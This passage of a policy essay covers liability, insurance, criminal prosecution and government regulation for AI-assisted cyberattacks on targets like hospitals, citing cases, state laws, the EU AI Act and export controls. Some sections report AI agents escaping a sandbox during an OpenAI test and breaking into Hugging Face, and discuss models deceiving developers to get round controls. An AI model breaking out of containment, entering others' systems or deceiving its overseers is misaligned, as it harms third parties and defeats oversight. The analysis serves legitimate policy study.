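Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for releasing a model's parameters, which is the riskier choice. Doing so leaves victims with less evidence than if the developer had kept the model on its own servers and logged its use. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, since a jury could decide that the release was itself careless, but only if a victim can trace an attack to the model.

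Liability could also make developers less willing to disclose misuse. Anthropic chose to publish its analysis of banned accounts. If every banned account could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would have good reason to object to the next report, and defenders would lose a useful source of information about attackers.

The second part of causation, showing that better safeguards would have stopped the attack, may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when the defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a sailor went overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The captain did not try to rescue him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipowner pay in full. Later, in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, the court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes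 a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A developer that carelessly removed its ransomware safeguards, and whose model then wrote ransomware, would be in a similar position.

When a model clearly malfunctions, Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. His examples are mostly chatbots that encourage suicide or delusions, but one of his possible definitions of a malfunction is behaviour that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. Ransomware from a model whose published policy forbids it might meet that definition, but a test program that the model wrote for someone who lied plausibly about who they were would not.

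These doctrines help a victim who can already connect the attack to a particular model, just as the sailor's family knew which ship he had fallen from. Until victims can learn which model an attacker used, many strong claims will not reach court, which is one reason a developer might expect to bear only a tenth of the loss.

### Losses too large to pay

A company can't pay more than it has, so liability stops working as an incentive once a possible loss exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better than strict liability because a developer can avoid bankruptcy by showing that it took care. In his example, a company worth $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns below, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each programme to the expected loss, first for society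 as a whole and then for a strictly liable developer that can lose at most $5 billion.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

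The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Negligence improves on this if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer then pays $50 million and owes no damages, compared with an expected cost of $60 million for the basic programme. Under the Hand formula, though, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million in expected harm. If courts insist on that standard, the developer is better off choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy, so in this example negligence does better than strict liability only if courts set a lower standard than the formula implies.

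Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule gives enough incentive at this scale. He adds that a company already facing ruin may take bigger risks, since only a very large profit could save it.

Noema's essay proposes punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. Weil has suggested allowing them for near misses, in which an attack does modest damage but the same carelessness could have caused a loss too large to insure. If a careless release carried a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, a court could add some of the $2 billion in expected harm to the award in a smaller case. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and a small error in that estimate would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars.

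### What insurance can add

Liability insurance turns the risk of a lawsuit into an annual premium. An insurer that expected to cover the full cost of the $500 million attack would charge at least $30 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The developer would save $25 million on its premium by spending $20 million on safety. Insurers can also require specific precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, standard in many industries during the 2010s.

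This works only if developers are liable. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, the insurer's bill falls to about $3 million without the safeguard and $0.5 million with it, and a $2.5 million discount won't cover a $20 million safeguard. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), responding to a suggestion by California's advisers that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they create.

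Developers can't currently buy nearly enough insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that OpenAI has at most about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which wouldn't cover the $500 million attack. Insurers can't see how companies use or control their models, and they fear that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, as would happen if attackers used the same jailbreak against hospitals everywhere.

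Insurance cover for AI is shrinking for ordinary businesses. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. This matters particularly to deployers because they may also recover little from developers. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' fees. The hospital never signed those terms, so they wouldn't limit its claim against OpenAI. But if it sued the maker of a coding assistant that the intruder had used, that company could recover little from OpenAI and might have no insurance either.

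A few start-ups, including Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are trying to price these risks. An employee of the latter, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their clients avoid liability. The history of cyber insurance gives some reason for doubt. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check its customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are also sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They note that California's 2025 AI safety law does not focus on liability, unlike the bill its governor vetoed a year earlier.

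Governments could make insurance compulsory. Weil and colleagues favour this for some AI risks, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed following US nuclear law, which combines compulsory insurance with a government backstop for the largest losses. Compulsory cover would guarantee victims some money even if the developer went bankrupt, and would give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards before an attack. CSIS objects that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, at known sites under a single regulator. Regulators could enforce a requirement against the few companies that sell access to the most capable models, but would find it much harder to enforce against a foreign developer with no US assets that publishes an open-weight model.

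## The case that responsibility lies with attackers and those nearer the harm

Opponents of developer liability start from a difference in intent. An intruder who uses a language model to attack a hospital means to encrypt its records, while the company that trained the model has no such aim and most of its customers use it for ordinary work. These opponents would first hold the intruder, the hospital and its software supplier responsible. They would hold the developer responsible only if it had set out to help criminals, or come close to doing so.

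American courts have often taken a similar view of general-purpose products. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for helping the group. The Supreme Court ruled against the family because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers on similar grounds. Both suits accused companies of aiding a crime, which requires proving more than carelessness, so the rulings leave room for a negligence claim.

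A repair also protects the hospital against more attackers than a refusal does. If the supplier fixes the flaw and the hospital installs the fix, the intruder can't get in that way, whether he is using Astra, an open-weight model or no model. But an intruder whom OpenAI refuses to help can try another model. Many organisations still have such repairs to make. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports on a wave of attacks in South Korea in early October that regulators suspect AI agents carried out. The regulators reviewed 555 financial firms, found security deficiencies at 130 of them, and now plan to make chief executives and boards more accountable.

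This argument is more convincing about who should prevent attacks than about who should compensate the victims. Software licences usually limit a supplier's liability to its customers, so a hospital that sued its software supplier instead of the model developer might recover very little.

### What a prosecutor must prove

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and several of its offences would fit the attack on the hospital.

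| Provision | What the user must have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information | Copying patient records |
| 1030(a)(4) | Knowingly accessed a computer without authorisation, intending to defraud, and obtained something of value | Using the billing system to redirect payments |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sent a program or command and intentionally caused damage without authorisation | Encrypting the records |
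| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | Crashing a server while exploring the network |
| 1030(a)(7) | Made a threat or demand connected with such an attack in order to extort money | Demanding a ransom |

None of these offences depends on which tool the attacker used. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares the model to a human accomplice, whose help would not reduce the main offender's guilt. In June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on existing criminal laws.

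An attacker can't excuse himself by saying that an AI agent chose the commands. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and did far more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to get into the computers but not that he intended the damage. Congress has since rewritten the damage provisions, but *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) still cites the case as guidance on AI agents, because the program kept spreading without further orders from Morris.

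Intent is harder to prove when the user's instructions are vague. If the intruder names the hospital and tells an agent to break in, he plainly intends the access. If he asks only for a list of the hospital's patients and the agent breaks in to get it, prosecutors must show that he meant it to break in, or that he deliberately avoided finding out how it would get the list. The hospital technician would have a good defence if her agent entered a neighbouring clinic's network, because she never intended it to.

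### People charged after using a chatbot

An AI tool plays a small part in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) against the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. They worked for a company that hosted data for US government agencies until it fired them both in an online meeting in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Muneeb spent the next hour deleting about 96 government databases, and that he twice asked an AI tool how to clear the logs that would show what had happened. The indictment lists those questions as steps in a conspiracy. He would have faced the same computer-fraud charges if he had found the answers in a manual.

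In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. It was his brother who had consulted the AI tool.

The Akhter case also shows how much those nearer the harm can do to prevent it. The company gave both brothers access to sensitive government data even though they had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015. It disabled Sohaib's account at 4:50 pm, and his attempt to get back in five minutes later failed, but Muneeb's account still worked and he used it to delete databases. Disabling both accounts together would have saved them all. A refusal from the AI tool might have left more evidence for investigators, but it would have come too late to save the first databases, because Muneeb had begun deleting them before he asked it his first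 question.

Chatbot records can also help prosecutors prove what a defendant knew. In Sydney, police accuse Christopher Duff of using ChatGPT to write software that downloaded almost 9,000 sensitive documents from a court website. He has pleaded not guilty. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that prosecutors want to use his conversations as evidence. Duff's lawyer suggested that prosecutors must prove he knew he had no authority to see the documents, and that recklessness would not be enough. The lawyer also said Duff had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised. A court could read that question as a sign that he suspected wrongdoing or that he was honestly unsure.

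South Korean police accuse seven people of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, and of using AI tools against 60 of them. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded about $272,000 in total from 38 victims. *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026) lists network intrusion and extortion among the suspected offences, both of which were crimes long before chatbots existed. Police have referred the alleged ringleader to prosecutors.

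### Suing people who abuse a model

A company can sue the abusers itself, as Microsoft did in December 2024. It accused a network it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' exposed login details, using them to get into AI services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and reselling the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The buyers used the service to make sexual images, often of celebrities, rather than to hack, but a company could bring much the same claims against people who used stolen access to write ransomware.

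Before Microsoft had publicly named any defendant, the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Speed is the main advantage of a civil suit, since arresting someone abroad can take years. Microsoft says members of the group began blaming one another after the seizure, and calls the effect a powerful deterrent. Their quarrels are good evidence that the seizure disrupted the group, but they don't show that it deterred anyone else.

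The stolen login details also made Microsoft's case easier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to use a computer system doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who jailbreaks a model therefore probably breaks a contract but commits no computer crime until he uses the output against someone else's system.

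The developer can still sue that customer for breaking the contract. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* describes what is probably the first suit by an AI laboratory against a user over how he used its product. xAI accuses the man of using its chatbot to make child sexual abuse material, while the company faces many suits over sexual images that the chatbot generated. Such a suit punishes the user and also lets the developer argue publicly that the user was to blame.

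### The developer's defences

If the hospital sues the developer, the developer will probably argue that the intruder's crime was an **intervening cause**. Courts once treated almost any deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. Most now make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. For example, a hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger can be liable if the stranger steals from the room. A developer that switched off its ransomware classifier would be in a similar position.

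A developer may do better by arguing that it owed the victim no duty. New York's highest court accepted this argument from gun makers in 2001, in a suit by people shot with illegally obtained handguns and by victims' relatives. A suit against OpenAI now raises a similar question about chatbots. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

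The intervening-cause defence is weaker when an AI agent carries out the attack. If a model only writes an exploit, the attacker still has to choose to run it. If he orders an agent to attack, the developer's product carries out everything after his decision, so it is harder to argue that his crime came between the product and the harm. If an agent misbehaves on its own, there may be no outside criminal to blame, and California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy instead.

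The developer might also argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable. The hospital only has to show that the developer should have foreseen harm of this general kind, not this particular attack. A company that tests whether its model can write exploits will struggle to claim that nobody expected one. It could more plausibly say that it didn't foresee a jailbreak if its own staff and outside testers had searched hard for weaknesses. The defence is getting weaker for agents that stray. After the Hugging Face incident, Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said that proving someone could have anticipated another such incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

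If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer's usage terms and contractual disclaimers don't limit the hospital's claim against the developer, because the hospital never agreed to them. The terms do let the developer ban the attacker and sue him, perhaps for whatever the developer has to pay the hospital, but a lawsuit is worth little if he has no money. They also help to show that the developer forbade the misuse, unless it never enforced them. Contracts matter more between a developer and a deployer, which can agree in advance who pays if an agent does damage. Anyone else whose network the agent enters can still sue either company.

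Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects an online service from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a criminal posts ransomware on a forum, the forum's owner can usually rely on it. A developer whose model wrote the ransomware would find this harder, because a company that is even partly responsible for creating content loses the protection for that content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. The developer's argument would be stronger if the model had only copied an exploit from someone's website. It would be very weak if an agent had encrypted a hospital's servers, because running a command isn't publishing. Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges.

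Congress could create a new immunity from liability. Tucker (2026) suggests in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the recent incidents may start a fight like the one over Section 230. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that the AI laboratories are asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposes it.

The developer could also argue that the model's output is protected speech. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but that doesn't protect everything a program does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the software did. Another appeals court ruled in 1997 that relatives of murder victims could sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that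 it meant to help murderers, a concession no major AI developer would make about criminals using its model. The judge in the Character Technologies case declined at an early stage to rule that a chatbot's output is speech. An explanation of how ransomware works has a much better claim to protection than working ransomware, and a break-in carried out by an AI agent has almost none.

### When a company could itself be guilty

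Prosecutors could charge a developer or deployer with helping a user's crime, but they would have to prove that it wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security illustrates this requirement with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, rewrote prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. A jury convicted three of its officers, and two more pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. This was not a ruling that FedEx had done nothing wrong, and its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

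By this reasoning, a company doesn't become an accomplice merely by knowing that some of its many customers are criminals, though it probably would if it stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and advertised it to ransomware gangs. OpenAI's Daybreak Red models are a less obvious case because OpenAI trains them to refuse less. But it offers them to vetted defenders and monitors their use, so prosecutors would struggle to show that it wanted anyone to commit a crime.

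A senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools should not generally be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking about digital assets, and his speech doesn't bind future prosecutors.

A company could also be guilty of some crimes through its own recklessness. Indiana prosecutors made this argument against Ford after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. A similar prosecution succeeded against Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. According to Just Security, the current risk to AI developers is low, but it would rise for a developer that received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and chose not to add feasible safeguards.

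Calo also doubts that a criminal case over the autonomous attacks would succeed. He said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is stricter than the usual definition, under which a person is reckless if they consciously ignore a serious and unjustified risk. Releasing a model with well-tested but imperfect safeguards would probably not be reckless under either definition.

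Cohen and colleagues see more legal risk for companies that test agents with safeguards off and a route to the internet. They argue that prosecutors could use the hacking law's recklessness provision, 1030(a)(5)(B). But that provision applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. A company running a careless test might recklessly cause damage without intending to enter anyone else's computer. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents into other networks, and that an agent's own intention would be hard to attribute to its developer.

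A court might get round this problem by treating an agent like an employee. A company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and partly for its benefit. Just Security raises the possibility, but it would be a large step in a criminal case. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes.

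### Attackers who can't be found or can't pay

Prosecution does little for the hospital if nobody can find the attacker. Starting in December 2025, someone used Claude for about a month to attack Mexican government agencies and stole a large amount of tax and voter data. The attacker was still unknown when Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) appeared in February. Microsoft did name its defendants, but collecting damages from someone in Iran would be harder.

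Developers also know that such attacks happen. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude to infiltrate and extort at least 17 organisations (Daily Express, *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in unprecedented cybercrime spree*, 2025). The Mexican attacks began about four months later. After several such disclosures, developers can hardly call another extortion campaign unforeseeable.

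Opponents of developer liability can reply that everyone else could read the same warnings. A hospital that read about the 17 victims in August and still hadn't repaired a published flaw by December also ignored a foreseeable risk. They can also say that an attacker's inability to pay is a reason to compensate the victim, perhaps from a public fund, but does not prove that the developer did anything wrong. Both points are fair, but neither excuses a careless developer.

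Courts can divide fault among several parties. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the fault for the hospital's $10 million loss to the intruder, 20% to the hospital and 10% to the developer, and the intruder can't be found. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital collects $1 million from the developer and nothing from the intruder. In a state with full joint liability, the developer owes $8 million, which is everything except the hospital's own share, and must try to recover the intruder's share from him. Some states also make a defendant cover the attacker's share if the defendant was at fault for failing to guard against that particular attack.

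## The case for rules set and enforced by governments

Supporters of government regulation want a public authority to act before an attack, by setting minimum safeguards, testing powerful models and blocking the release of unsafe ones. A jury, by contrast, can divide up the hospital's $10 million loss only after the intruder has encrypted the records. Most supporters would keep the companies' own safeguards and the victims' right to sue, but they don't think the two together are enough.

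Voluntary safeguards worry supporters of government rules because a company can withdraw its own promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, says that Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves over social media and that this failed.

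Lawsuits give a developer too little incentive to invest in safety when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, as in Ramakrishnan's example of a company that picks a $10 million safety programme over the $200 million one that would be best for society. A regulator could require the better programme. It would have to know roughly what each programme achieves, which is difficult, but it could demand the company's test results before release, whereas a court sees them only after an attack, if at all.

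*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes an ambitious version of this view. US agencies would sort models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The analogy is more convincing for the examiners than for the hazard levels. An inspector can measure how much dangerous material a nuclear site holds, but a model's hacking ability depends partly on the tools and time testers give it, so two honest examiners could put the same model at different levels.

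### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the most demanding rules now in force. Its AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and it puts the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

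- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 15 times the cost of the $20 million safeguard in the earlier examples.

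A code of practice details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks, including help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Each signatory sets its own risk levels, explains how it will respond at each, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. It must report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

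Neither text lists the requests a model must refuse. A developer can use refusal training, classifiers, verified access or some mixture, as long as it can defend its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows a model to help the hospital technician. But the developer also makes the first decision about how much risk is acceptable, and the Commission has to find fault with that decision afterwards.

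The Act also exempts research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. This could matter for cases like the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test. OpenAI might rely on the exemption for its unreleased model, but the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and another company's production servers are real-world conditions, even if OpenAI never meant to test anything there.

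### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even as the US government has opposed state regulation. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, follows this approach. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new model. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

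SB 53 therefore makes a company keep its promises but mostly lets it choose them. For instance, OpenAI could rewrite its framework in August if it published any material change, and its reasons, within 30 days. The fine is also small. A company that saved $20 million by skipping a safeguard would keep most of that money unless the state could prove many separate violations.

The law's definition of a catastrophic risk leaves out most cyber misuse. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a person supervised each step could fall outside the definition however much damage it did. If criminals used one jailbreak in separate attacks on 400 hospitals, and each hospital lost $10 million, the losses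 would total $4 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold.

Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but they don't have to tell the public. KQED reported that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

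The second reason is less certain than the first. SB 53 covers one kind of incident that harms nobody, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes such incidents when they occur in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so California could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

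The gap is wider for misuse. Suppose a patient dies because the intruder's ransomware delayed her treatment. SB 53 requires developers to report a death caused by the theft of a model's parameters or by loss of control over the model. The intruder stole no parameters and the model followed his instructions, so the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the attack also met the definition of a catastrophe.

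Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. SB 53 takes a small step towards this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a summary of expected risks is a poor substitute for a report that an agent has broken into another company's systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong but doesn't consider the work finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his earlier bill, and legislators softened this one after the industry objected.

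New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reports would help officials warn other likely victims, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts, so a near miss would stay private in New York as well.

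Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If a company switched off its ransomware classifier, an auditor could discover this before any victim did. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

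### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

No US statute creates a process for blocking an unsafe model, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to much the same effect. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote privately to Anthropic.

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

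Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

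Both grounds were open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

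Lutnick ended the order in two steps, exempting certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrawing the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported.

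The episode partly supports the case for regulation, because a government acted within days and obtained a stronger safeguard. But export law was a poor tool for preventing misuse. It restricts access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

The process also had few checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He said the government makes its own assessments of model risks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should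 do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that without broader safety rules, the department may only be able to issue one-off private orders.

The official alternative is a voluntary scheme under an executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate, so the scheme is voluntary only in a limited sense. The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

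### Proposals in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious federal proposals as of early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
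|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

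The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, because evaluators would test a model before its own developer used it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help victims of autonomous misbehaviour, but it might not help the hospital, because the intruder intended everything the agent did.

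In September a bipartisan group of senators sought to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Users who hack are already criminally liable, so the larger change would be for makers. The effect on makers would depend largely on whether prosecutors had to prove that a developer was reckless or only careless, since criminal punishment for ordinary carelessness would give companies a strong reason to refuse a technician's legitimate requests.

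Earlier proposals failed partly because of how they treated state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. The draft's definitions were better suited to cyber misuse in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum notes that it didn't require a single catastrophic incident, or actual harm before a company had to report. The first FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

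Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a separate Senate draft that would create a duty of care and a power to block releases, while overriding state AI laws. Several of these negotiations involve the same bargain. A single national rule is easier to follow, but if Congress passed a weak one and overrode the state laws, the public could have less protection than it has now.

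### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the hosts that run models, the deployers that build them into products, and users. It also calls on governments to modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. OpenAI cites its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

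The division makes sense because each party controls a different part of an attack. But a duty to secure one's own systems is narrower than a duty to prevent misuse. A developer could protect its servers perfectly and still sell a model that writes ransomware. The duty on users would improve security at the hospital, but it is unlikely to deter the intruder, who is also a user and is already breaking the law.

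Giving duties to several parties may also divide the blame among them. If the law requires the hospital to repair known flaws, the developer can point to the hospital's failure to do so when the hospital sues. This would be fair if the hospital could have made the repair, but less fair to a small hospital with no security staff, unless the public funding that OpenAI recommends reaches it first.

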